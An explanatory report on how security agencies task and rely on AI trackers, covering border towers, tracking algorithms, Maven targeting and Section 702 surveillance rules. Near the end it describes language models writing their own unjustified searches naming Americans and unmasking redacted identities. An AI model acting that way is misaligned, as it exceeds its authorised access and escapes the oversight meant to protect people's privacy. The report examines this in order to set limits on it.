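# How National Security Agencies Should Task and Rely on AI Tracking and Threat Detection

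## What AI tracking and threat detection systems do

Intelligence services, armed forces and police use AI systems to follow people, vehicles and vessels, to match faces and number plates to names, and to pick out possible threats from more data than their staff could look through. In this report, a *tracker* is any AI system that follows, identifies or flags people, objects or activity for an agency, and the *supplier* is the company that builds or runs the tracker or the AI model inside it. Some trackers work on live video and radar, others on files collected years ago. Their technology differs a good deal, but they share a chain of steps that begins with a sensor or a database and ends with somebody stopping a car, opening an inquiry, or deciding to leave a person alone.

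The agency decides two things about that chain: tasking and reliance. *Tasking* is the instruction that specifies what a tracker should look for, in which data, for what purpose and for how long. For example, an agency might task a tracker to look for people on foot in the feeds from four specific camera towers until the end of March, so that patrols can intercept unlawful crossings. *Reliance* is how far the agency lets a tracker's output determine what it does next. A supervisor who sends a patrol on every report relies on the tracker more heavily than one who watches the video first, even if both have bought the same software.

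### From the sensor to the decision

Most of the steps are publicly known in the case of the US border, where US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs surveillance towers. The Markup (2024) described a slide in which CBP officials sketched how detection and tracking might work in future. A person walking through scrubland towards a tower at night would set off a ground sensor, which would alert the tower. The tower's software would identify, classify and track whatever was there, and people would then take over.

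A border tower's work can be divided into four tasks. *Collection* is the gathering of raw data, here by radar, thermal and optical sensors. *Detection* determines whether anything is there. Software examines each video frame, draws a box around whatever resembles a person, vehicle or animal, and gives the box a confidence score. *Association* links that box to boxes in earlier frames, so that separate sightings of one walker become a single track. *Identification* establishes what the thing is and sometimes who it is, though at a border tower it is usually only what. GDIT, a contractor that supplied 200 of the existing towers in Texas, uses models that their developer trained to tell a cow from a person, and a person with a backpack from a person with a long rifle, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026).

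*Scoring* then puts a number on how well the track fits the tasking. If the number exceeds the *threshold*, the tracker issues an *alert*, which is a report that a person, object or event may be what the agency told it to look for. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. *Human review* comes next. On the northern border, specialists do much of this review. They watch the camera and ground-sensor feeds, answer agents' radio calls and write intelligence reports. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Border Patrol had filled 88 of the 115 specialist posts at the end of fiscal year 2024. It had filled 57 per cent of those in the Swanton sector, where the number of ground sensors had grown from 804 to 1,393 in five years. In the last step, *action*, an agent may drive out to the walker.

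Real systems reorder these steps and repeat some of them. The alert threshold is the last of several cut-offs. In the standard design for video tracking, the program discards low-confidence detections before association starts. An agency can therefore choose its alert threshold carefully and still miss the walker, because the program discarded the detection several steps earlier, at a cut-off the supplier chose.

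### How a tracker keeps hold of one person

Association, the step that links detections of the same object across frames, gets less attention than face recognition, but every later step depends on it. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, starting with a simple program called SORT. For every new frame, SORT predicts where each tracked object will be, matches those predictions to the new detections, and updates the tracks.

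Suppose a walker's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Its left edge is at pixel 200 and has been moving right by 4 pixels a frame, so the program predicts a left edge of 204. In the new frame, the detector returns two boxes, one at 206 and one at 260. The program compares each with the prediction by computing *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The box at 206 shares 38 pixels of width with the prediction out of a combined 42, so it scores 0.90. The box at 260 does not overlap the prediction, so it scores 0. When many people are in view, an algorithm finds the set of pairings with the highest total score and rejects any pair below a matching threshold. The program then corrects the walker's position to somewhere between the predicted 204 and the observed 206, and revises the speed.

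When a detection matches no track, the program starts a provisional track and confirms it only after it has lasted a minimum number of frames. If a track stops matching detections, the program keeps predicting its path for a while, in case the person has stepped behind a tree, and then drops the track.

Suppose two people, A and B, meet on a narrow path. They nearly stop as they squeeze past each other, with A's left edge at 116 and B's at 124, so the program predicts that both will stay put. For a few frames, one hides the other. (Detectors also delete boxes that overlap heavily, treating them as duplicates of one object.) When both are visible again, they have passed each other, with A now at 124 and B at 116. The correct pairing scores 0.67 for each person, but the wrong one scores a perfect 1.0, so the program chooses it and A's track follows B from then on. Both tracks look unbroken,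 so the output doesn't show that a switch occurred.

To avoid confusing one person with another, a tracker can compare appearance as well as position. It stores a numerical description of each person's clothing and build, and uses it alongside the overlap of the boxes to match people between frames. Wenninger and Skantze (2026), in *Face versus Body Tracking for Human–Robot Interaction*, tested this on 20 clips they filmed in an office through a social robot's camera. Their basic tracker gave a person the wrong identity 78 times. Replacing the detector's boxes with hand-corrected ones only reduced the count to 71, which suggests that most of the errors came from matching boxes between frames. With the corrected boxes, a much longer memory for lost tracks reduced the count to 54, and appearance matching reduced it to 25. When applied to faces, though, appearance matching raised the count from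 102 to 188, apparently because people turned their heads or covered their faces. The study had only 16 participants, and two crowded clips produced 46 of the 54 errors that occurred with the longer memory, so the proportions will not carry over to a border or a railway station, although the mechanism should.

Trackers can also confuse people with one another in scenes that aren't crowded. An early version of the tracker that Yang and colleagues built, which matched people by position alone, scored about 67 for detection and 68 for association on videos averaging 127 people per image. On videos of dancers, with about eight people per image, it scored 80 for detection but only 39 for association. The dancers' abrupt changes of direction probably explain the lower association score, since their similar looks couldn't affect a tracker that ignored appearance. People trying to avoid a patrol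 may also change direction as they move.

Trackers also make more identity errors when people are close together. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026), a comparison of pedestrian trackers, failures to keep the same identity rose by between 2.3 and 13.5 percentage points when the nearest neighbour was 0.3–0.4 metres away rather than 0.7–0.8. One-second gaps in detection had a larger effect than close neighbours. A swapped track attaches one person's history to another, so an agency may get an alert that correctly describes what happened but attributes it to the wrong person, while a broken track may produce no alert. *GateTrace* (2026) reports both problems at the tunnel entrances of a football stadium, where tracks switched between people or broke into fragments, and crossings were missing from the count. The paper notes that a missing crossing leaves no entry for anyone to inspect.

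### Four families of tracker

The family of systems that does *object tracking in imagery and sensor data* includes border towers and Maven, the US military's programme for analysing drone and satellite pictures. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would support a network of 890 autonomous border towers, FedScoop reported. EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the expansion, cites GAO as the source for a plan to increase the number of surveillance towers of all kinds from 830 to 2,300 by 2034.

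*Identity matching* checks whether a face, fingerprint or number plate belongs to someone or something already on file. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which like CBP is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), do this with a phone app. According to DHS's *Mobile Fortify* inventory entry, the app sends a photograph or fingerprints to CBP, whose software compares them with existing records and returns possible matches with biographical details. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. Face matching software generally turns a face into a list of numbers and finds the stored lists closest to it. There is always a closest list, even when the person is in no database, so the system needs a similarity cut-off below which it returns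 nothing. Matching plates is simpler, since a reader converts the image to text and looks it up, but this identifies only the vehicle and not the driver. CBP combines plate readers with its other border surveillance, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the CBP License Plate Reader Technology* (2020).

*Risk scoring* turns recorded facts about a person, or a pattern of behaviour, into a number, and needs no camera. ICE's "Hurricane Score" rates how likely an immigrant is to abscond from a programme that lets some people live in the community while their cases are pending. Fortune (2024) reported that the factors include the number of violations, the time spent in the programme and whether the person has a travel document. Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief information officer, wrote that the score informs officers' decisions but does not make them.

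The newest family is *language models that search and summarise stored intelligence*. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes analysts days or weeks. These models fit the chain of steps least well. A summary is prose, usually with no score attached, so the agency may have no threshold to set. An analyst who reads only the summary also cannot tell which documents the model passed over.

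### Four degrees of reliance

Any of these systems can carry more or less of a decision. Four degrees cover most of the ground.

| Degree | What the output settles | What staff still see | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search aid | Where a person looks first | All the material, if they choose to look | An analyst asks a language model for reports about a vessel |
| Filter | What a person sees at all | Only what the tracker lets through | A tower sends selected images in place of full video |
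| Recommender | Which answer a person considers first | The proposed answer, with some of the evidence | A phone app shows an officer a possible face match |
| Trigger | What happens next | The result, afterwards | A ground sensor's signal turns a tower's camera |

A system's degree of automation depends on how people use it. A face recognition system meant to make recommendations becomes a trigger if an officer detains someone on a match without checking anything else. A higher degree of automation doesn't always mean more serious consequences. For example, a camera that automatically turns for no reason does almost no harm.

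Filters are the easiest systems to underrate, because a human still makes every visible decision. GDIT's new tower recognises images on the spot, so it doesn't need to send full-quality video to human monitors, Washington Technology reported. This saves bandwidth and staff time, but if the software mistakes a person for a cow, the monitors may never get the chance to correct it. New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security reviewed the country's two intelligence agencies. Neither relied on AI outputs for decisions, according to *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), but they used AI for jobs such as triaging large bodies of data for human analysis. Triage still amounts to reliance if analysts never open the lowest-ranked material, because the system's ranking is then the final decision on it.

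Official descriptions need similarly careful reading. CBP has a tool that searches social media for possible threats and passes what it finds to an officer. Its output is not "the sole basis for action or decision making", according to DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* entry. Yet DHS also rates the tool "high-impact". The White House budget office reserves that label for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Both statements can be true, because an output can be a main reason for a decision without being the only one.

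### What is known and what people infer

The public knows most about AI used in border and immigration work, because US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI. Nextgov reported that DHS listed 238 uses for 2025, including 86 in law enforcement, of which 35 were high-impact. The inventory, which the website DHS AI Explorer republishes, leaves out classified and sensitive uses.

There is much less evidence about how intelligence agencies use AI. In a 2020 study commissioned by the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, RUSI, a London defence think tank, drew up an early list of uses: machine translation, speaker identification, object recognition, the triage of material from bulk collection, and behavioural analysis of individuals. Since then officials have mostly spoken in general terms. The FBI's deputy director says the bureau is turning to AI to identify threats and act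 on them faster, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the NSA is setting up a mission centre for AI and that the CIA has reorganised its technology offices. Such announcements are decent evidence that the agencies are adopting AI, but they contain almost nothing about how the agencies task it, what thresholds they set or how far they rely on it.

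Outsiders have to infer what these systems do. The campaign group Privacy International based *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. It concluded that the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movement and identify targets. For its longer report on the UK, it also made assumptions based on how other countries use AI and what AI tools can do. This is a reasonable way to study a secret subject, but it shows what an agency could do more reliably than what it actually does.

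Agencies can also remove information they have already published. FedScoop reported that when DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, CBP lowered the rating of an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk-management answers it had previously filled in.

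## Deciding whether to give the watching to a machine

An agency might rely on a tracker for any of six reasons: it may hold more data than its staff can view, events may move faster than people can respond, watchers' attention lapses, software may find links that no analyst would, staff are scarce, and rival powers are adopting AI too. Each reason is true in some cases, but they need different kinds of evidence. For example, an agency can easily document a staff shortage, but that doesn't show whether the software can do the work of the staff it lacks.

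### Volume, speed and rivals

The easiest argument for software to check is that there is too much video for people to watch. Having one person watch one feed from each of the 890 proposed border towers around the clock would take 2,670 eight-hour shifts a day, not counting breaks. The 88 specialists on the northern border could cover only a small fraction of those shifts. Without software, realistically, nobody would watch most of the feeds, and even a mediocre detector may be better than that.

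An agency that is short of staff still needs a detector that works. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study by a committee advising the US government, argued that agencies need a more demanding criterion than "it's better than doing nothing". After an attack, officials come under pressure to deploy something new before they know whether it can tell the people of interest from everyone else. If it can't, staff lose time to its alerts that they would have spent on other work, which can worsen the shortage the agency bought it to relieve.

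Speed is a good reason to give the watching to a machine when people would have to decide in minutes and under stress, but it matters much less when an analyst has a week. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. One case can't settle how often the machine is right and the crew wrong, but it shows that slow and frightened human judgment is a poor benchmark.

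Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. If an opponent can find and hit a missile battery in minutes, a defender who needs hours to respond has a real problem. But a rival's decision to buy a system is not evidence that it works. The need to keep up with rivals also has little bearing on a police force or a border agency, because their opponents mostly don't have AI trackers of their own.

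### What happens to people who watch for hours

The oldest evidence in favour of machines concerns attention. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in a laboratory by having air force observers watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They detected fewer of these jumps after the first half hour. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent in 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

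Psychologists still disagree about what changes in the watcher. Most analyse the question with signal detection theory, which separates *sensitivity* from the *criterion*. Sensitivity is how far apart targets and background are in the watcher's impressions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the watcher reports it. Suppose that empty scrubland makes an impression averaging 0 and a person walking through it makes one averaging 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A watcher who reports everything above 1 will catch 84 per cent of the walkers and will also report 16 per cent of the empty scenes. If the criterion drifts up to 2 while sensitivity stays the same, the watcher will catch only 50 per cent of the walkers and report 2 per cent of the empty scenes.

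Klein and Feltmate find that the criterion often drifts in this way. The evidence for a loss of sensitivity is more contested, partly because watchers raise so few false alarms that a drifting criterion can look like failing perception. One explanation for the drift is that people start a shift expecting more targets than there are, then adjust as hours pass without any. On a quiet stretch of border, that would lead them to report less and less. A tracker's alert threshold is also a criterion, but it stays where the agency set it throughout the shift.

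The laboratory findings don't always carry over to skilled people doing real work, which weakens the case for machines. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they read the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 per cent at the start of a session to 3.24 per cent by the 200th case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of whether vigilance declines in real working conditions, and their results conflicted.

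The mammogram readers set their own pace and stopped when they liked. Somebody watching live video can't slow it down, so that job is probably closer to Mackworth's clock test, while working through stored satellite pictures is closer to reading mammograms. If so, lapses in human attention are a strong reason to use a machine for live feeds but a weak reason to use one for archives.

A steady watcher isn't necessarily a good one, though. The same study cites an undercover operation in which airport baggage screeners missed over 70 per cent of mock knives, guns and explosives. A machine could beat that without being very good, but an agency can only know whether its own machine does better than its staff if it has tested both on the same material. It should also compare the kinds of error each makes. A tired guard who misses one walker may catch the next, whereas a detector that fails on people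 carrying large bundles will miss all of them until somebody notices.

### Maven

The US military's Maven programme is the best-known case of an armed force relying on AI for volume and speed. It began in 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating an "algorithmic warfare" team led by Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts the programme's history using interviews with the soldiers, officials and contractors involved. The team's first job was to teach software to recognise objects in drone video. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train it, according to an encyclopaedia article, *Project Maven*.

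The military sent the software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia that same month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which tracks civilian harm. Google, the first technology partner, pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role in AI targeting, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines feeds from satellites, drones and other sensors, runs detection software over them, and highlights images for analysts to review. Once an analyst proposes a target, the system sends the request up the chain of command for approval and then to a unit that can fire. Afterwards it can store the damage assessment. Before Maven, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data and did much of the matching and permission-seeking by hand.

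The 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 for the Iraq cell. The corps' leaders then set a new goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they chose and those they dismissed.

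The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, greatly expanded the use of Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another official said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, according to a September report, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marines told units at every level to give authorised personnel accounts. The Pentagon had already raised the contract ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

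### Targets struck and targets correctly identified

These figures all measure output, labour or adoption. To count correct identifications, someone would have to independently establish what was at a sample of the target locations and compare that with what Maven and its users concluded. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting.

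The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 deserves some discounting, because one figure comes from an exercise and the other from a war, and the 20 don't include the staff of at least 21 companies that were building and adjusting the software. But even if the true saving were tenfold rather than a hundredfold, it seems safe to conclude that Maven saves a lot of labour.

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is harder to assess. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss a picture of an empty barn, but it is very little time to work out who is inside a house.

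A high rate of strikes also does not show that the strikes achieved their purpose. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. By July the US commander in the region had reportedly told officials in Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still striking American forces in November.

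Public evidence on accuracy is thin. Shabibi examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, but the US military keeps secret how many of its strikes the software aided, so outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to the rise. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven picked out a vehicle that human watchers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in a strike. A survivor says that he and two friends, who died, were farm workers driving home, though the US military rejected his claim. A count of detections would include this as a success because Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but Maven could not determine whether the passengers were a threat.

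Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unless the military assesses the effects of operations that involve AI, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse."

### Too few attacks to learn from

Maven's detectors look for vehicles, buildings and people. Agencies have also hoped that software could use records of travel, purchases and phone calls to find people planning an attack before any analyst suspects them. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that this cannot work. Their main reason was that major terrorist attacks gave a model no pattern to learn, because they came only once or twice every few years and each involved different planning and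 methods. A bank's fraud model, by comparison, learns from many thousands of known frauds a year.

When an agency has records of only a few past attackers, software searching for what they have in common can turn up coincidences. Suppose the agency has 10,000 yes-or-no facts about each of ten past attackers, and each fact is true of half the population and unrelated to terrorism. The chance that a given fact is true of all ten attackers is one in 1,024, so about ten of the facts will fit every attacker by coincidence, and the software will find them. With 1,000 past attackers, there would almost certainly be no such coincidences.

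Jonas and Harper also rejected searching for anything unusual when there is no pattern to look for, since nearly everybody is unusual in some respect and a careful plotter will try to look ordinary. The National Research Council agreed, concluding that far more harmless activities than plots would look anomalous and that the false leads would exhaust any reasonable number of investigators. Because plots are rare, even accurate software would have this problem. The council also pointed to the lack of *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of which cases really were threats. A bank soon learns from its customers which of its fraud alerts were wrong, but an agency looking for terrorists rarely finds out, so it can't use past mistakes to improve its software.

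The committee was less dismissive than Jonas and Harper of searching for patterns that analysts already know from past plots. Such searches might expose a similar plot, and they would push plotters towards methods they hadn't tried before. But the committee wanted the results to serve only as a reason to investigate further.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). Taipale argued that software can learn from the more common acts that precede attacks, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons, and combine several such models, so it doesn't have to learn from attacks themselves. Experts who study how terrorists train can also take the attacker's role and write down what a plot would look like. Taipale added that the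 software needn't be right most of the time, because any improvement over chance helps an agency decide where to send scarce investigators.

The proposal to look for earlier acts solves only part of the problem. There are plenty of examples of identity theft, so a model can learn to detect it, but nearly all the thieves it finds will have no attack in mind. To pick out the terrorists, an agency needs to know how plotters differ from other identity thieves, and there are too few examples of plotters to learn this from.

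Both sides could claim support from an episode that Jonas and Harper describe. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched American records for people with traits he associated with terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 people included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong. But a random draw of 1,200 from some 300 million residents would almost never include even one hijacker, so by Taipale's standard the list was an enormous improvement over chance. The result is weakened, however, because Asher chose the traits after the attacks, when the hijackers and their methods were known. Traits that fit those attackers may be useless for finding the next ones.

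### Known suspects and recognisable objects

Looking for the connections of a person whom an agency already suspects is a different task, and Jonas and Harper favoured it. Two of the September 2001 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were suspects before the attack, and al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card, and one bought his ticket with another's frequent-flyer number. Any analyst could have followed these links. But the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days to open a case. Software that gathers a suspect's records quickly would have helped that agent, but it would not have made the search a priority.

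Taipale disagrees with Jonas and Harper less than the tone of their exchange suggests. His best example, finding a passenger who shares a frequent-flyer number with a known suspect, is the kind of search they recommend. He adds that to find the match, a computer may have to compare the numbers of passengers who have nothing to do with the suspect. Starting from a suspect makes the results more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily keep other people's data out of the search.

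Object recognition also avoids the problem of having too few examples. Lorries are common, people can label hundreds of thousands of pictures of them, and someone can usually check the algorithm's answer. When soldiers at the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they worked with the developers to improve it. Nobody can correct a predictor of terrorism in this way. But the difficulty returns as soon as an agency treats an object as evidence of intent. The National Research Council warned that judging people's intentions is far more subjective than judging their capabilities, and a man with a rifle in a border region may be a smuggler, a hunter or a farmer.

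### Whether newer models change the argument

Jonas, Harper and Taipale all wrote before large language models, which weaken part of the case against prediction. The National Research Council listed as an obstacle that most data on terrorists was free text, video and audio, but current models can process all three. They can also work from a written description, so an analyst can ask for messages that discuss acquiring explosives without first collecting thousands of examples. Jonas and Harper worried that false leads would consume years of investigators' time, but a model could read the whole file behind each lead and discard many leads before a person spent time on them. That would save labour but sacrifice some privacy, since the model would be reading the files of many innocent people.

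But more capable software doesn't have more attacks to learn from. A language model identifies plots based on accounts of past plots and the instructions someone wrote for it. It is rather like one of Taipale's experts playing the attacker, and its guesses also need checking against real cases. As one check, the committee proposed hiding the records of known terrorists in a large database to see whether the software found them. It regarded this as a minimum, because success with old plots proves little about new methods. The test is weaker still for a language model, because its training data probably included accounts of the September 2001 hijackers. Newer models therefore seem to be a real advance for searching and sifting, but a much smaller one for predicting who will attack.

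### When the machine is the better choice

The National Research Council favours using data mining where people and software together make better decisions than people alone. To test whether they do, an agency has to have the same staff work through similar material with and without the tracker. In 2008 the Council's committee found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the US programmes then searching databases for terrorist activity.

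Until an agency has done that for its own task, it can at least estimate the likely result. A machine will probably do better when it is looking for something it has seen thousands of times in similar conditions, and when somebody will later find out whether it was right. It is even more likely to do better if the feed would otherwise go unwatched, or be watched by a tired person while little happens. A border tower that looks for people on foot at night fits this description, provided that patrols record what they find. Its false alarms also do fairly little harm, since a patrol sent to check on what turns out to be a cow mostly loses time.

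The argument from attention mostly doesn't apply to analysts who go through stored images at their own pace, so the agency needs evidence that the software is more accurate than they are, or as accurate and faster. Air strikes are harder. A machine may well be better than people at finding vehicles and buildings, but the people who decide whether to strike need enough time to ask who is there, and the military has to check afterwards what it hit. Machines have least to offer in picking out unknown future attackers from travel or phone records, and an agency would do better to use its software and investigators on the suspects it already has.

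## Defining the task: purpose, data and legal authority

Once an agency decides to use a tracker, someone has to write down what it should look for. A sound tasking has eight parts: the question, the people or area it covers, the data the tracker may search, the outputs it may produce, the uses the agency rules out, how long the agency keeps the data, the date the tasking ends, and the official who approves it.

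Agencies rarely publish their taskings. The closest public model is a rule for searching communications that US agencies collect under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Before running a search, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not overly broad, and record the facts that justify the search, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review. A tasking needs more than this because a tracker, unlike a one-time search, may run for months after its author has moved to another job.

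### Turning "find suspicious vessels" into a tasking

Suppose a coast guard worries that ships are damaging undersea cables by dragging their anchors, and its director asks for software to "find suspicious vessels". The instruction doesn't define "suspicious", so two officers looking at the same ship's track might well disagree about it, and nobody could show that the software was wrong. The supplier would have to define it as whatever its model flags as unusual, which might be old ships or ships from particular countries.

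A version that someone could check might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which ships slowed by more than a third, or stopped broadcasting their position for over an hour, near a cable? |
| Coverage | Ships of 300 gross tonnage or more, within five nautical miles of two named cables |
| Data | Ships' position broadcasts, coastal radar, satellite radar images |
| Permitted outputs | The ship's identity number, its position, the time, and the condition it met |
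| Forbidden uses | Scoring crews or owners; using flag or nationality; passing alerts to immigration or fisheries staff |
| Retention | 30 days for tracks without an alert, two years for alerts |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
| Approval | The head of maritime operations, by name |

A tanker that slows from 12 knots to 7 when it is two miles from a cable meets the first condition, because it has lost more than a third of its speed. An officer can confirm that from the track in a minute. The alert gives the coast guard a reason to radio the ship, but it doesn't show that the crew meant harm, because engine trouble would look the same.

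The question also determines which data the tracker needs. Position broadcasts alone can't show whether a ship switched off its transmitter or sailed out of reception range, so the tracker also needs radar data to detect whether the ship was still in the area.

The coast guard can test the conditions on old records before it switches the system on. If 3,000 ships passed near the cables last month and 90 met a condition, duty officers should expect about three alerts a day. The precise wording creates a blind spot, because the system will miss a crew that damages a cable without slowing down or going silent. But the coast guard knows about this blind spot and can write a second tasking to cover it.

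Ships broadcast their positions for anyone to receive, so using AI to track them from these broadcasts raises few legal difficulties. If an agency wanted to read the crews' messages or find out where their phones had been, surveillance law would limit what it could search and how.

### Section 702 and the meaning of a query

Section 702 lets US agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American internet and telephone companies, without a warrant for each person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for choosing targets and handling the material, but not the individual targets. There were almost 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a Just Security essay from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance. When a target exchanges emails with an American,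 the agency gets the American's messages too. The NSA has refused to say how many of these messages it holds.

The programme's value is not seriously in doubt. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. The argument is mostly about what agencies may do with Americans' messages once they have them.

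Four bodies may search the raw material: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. The law defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve that material. Typing an American's email address into a search box is clearly a query, but it is less clear whether using software to scan every message as it arrives counts as one.

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures so that machine actions that identify, label or organise messages count as "processing", which is exempt from the query rules. The exemption ends when the software shows information to a person or uses it for an investigation on its own. The court approved the change, reasoning that a labelled message has no effect until somebody retrieves it. In 2024 it also approved a CIA system that mines data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst includes the system in a query. But the court did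 not exempt everything machines do. It worried that an algorithm might put an American on a no-fly list with no human involvement, which would count as using the data, not just processing it.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that the NSA and CIA systems resemble a modern search engine that uses a language model. The description fits, but redactions in the court's opinions make this hard to confirm. Such an engine matches documents to the analyst's question by meaning. It does this by comparing lists of numbers, as face matching software does.

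### How a language model strains the rules

The rules for searching for Americans apply when an analyst enters a term that identifies an American, such as a name or an email address, and the system records each term for auditors. A language model can find the same person without an identifier. In an example from Just Security, an analyst asks who is organising a protest. The model can return someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", and the log will show only a general question.

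A model can also write its own searches. Suppose an analyst asks who helped a foreign arms dealer arrange shipments, and records a good reason for asking. The model runs 40 searches, and six of them use the names of Americans it came across on the way. Nobody justified those six searches. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* concludes that current AI probably can't make queries lawfully by itself, because the rules require a factual justification before anyone opens the database. That conclusion would prevent a model from starting an inquiry, but it doesn't settle how far a model may go once a person has started one.

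The FBI had a similar problem with much simpler software. Its "Advanced Filter Function" let staff select a case file or a "facility", such as a phone number, and review the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department found that selecting an item ran a new query on raw data instead of just sorting earlier results. The government lacked the records to tell whether those queries had followed the rules, so the FBI switched the tool off, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

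The dispute has continued. The American Prospect (2026) reported that on 17 March 2026 the court renewed the programme's procedures for a year but objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages. The Brennan Center, relying on press accounts of the classified opinion, says that the FBI had adopted another filter and that the NSA and CIA were using similar ones. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the New York Times, reported that by April the Justice Department was appealing against the ruling.

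If choosing from a menu counts as a query, a search that a model writes should count too. An agency can have the system log every search the model runs and hold any that names an American until a person approves it. This wouldn't stop the search that found the protest organiser, because the model searched by meaning rather than by name. To cover such cases, the rules would have to apply to answers as well as search terms, so that an answer identifying an American would need the same justification as a search for that American.

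Two other protections weaken in the same way. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must file a request. A model that reads many reports together may work out who USP1 is without anyone filing a request. Agencies must also delete most material about Americans after five years unless an official finds in writing that it has intelligence value. Just Security points out that a model could draft thousands of these findings faster than any official could read them properly. There is no public evidence that an agency has used a model in either way, but current models could do both.

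### After the law lapsed

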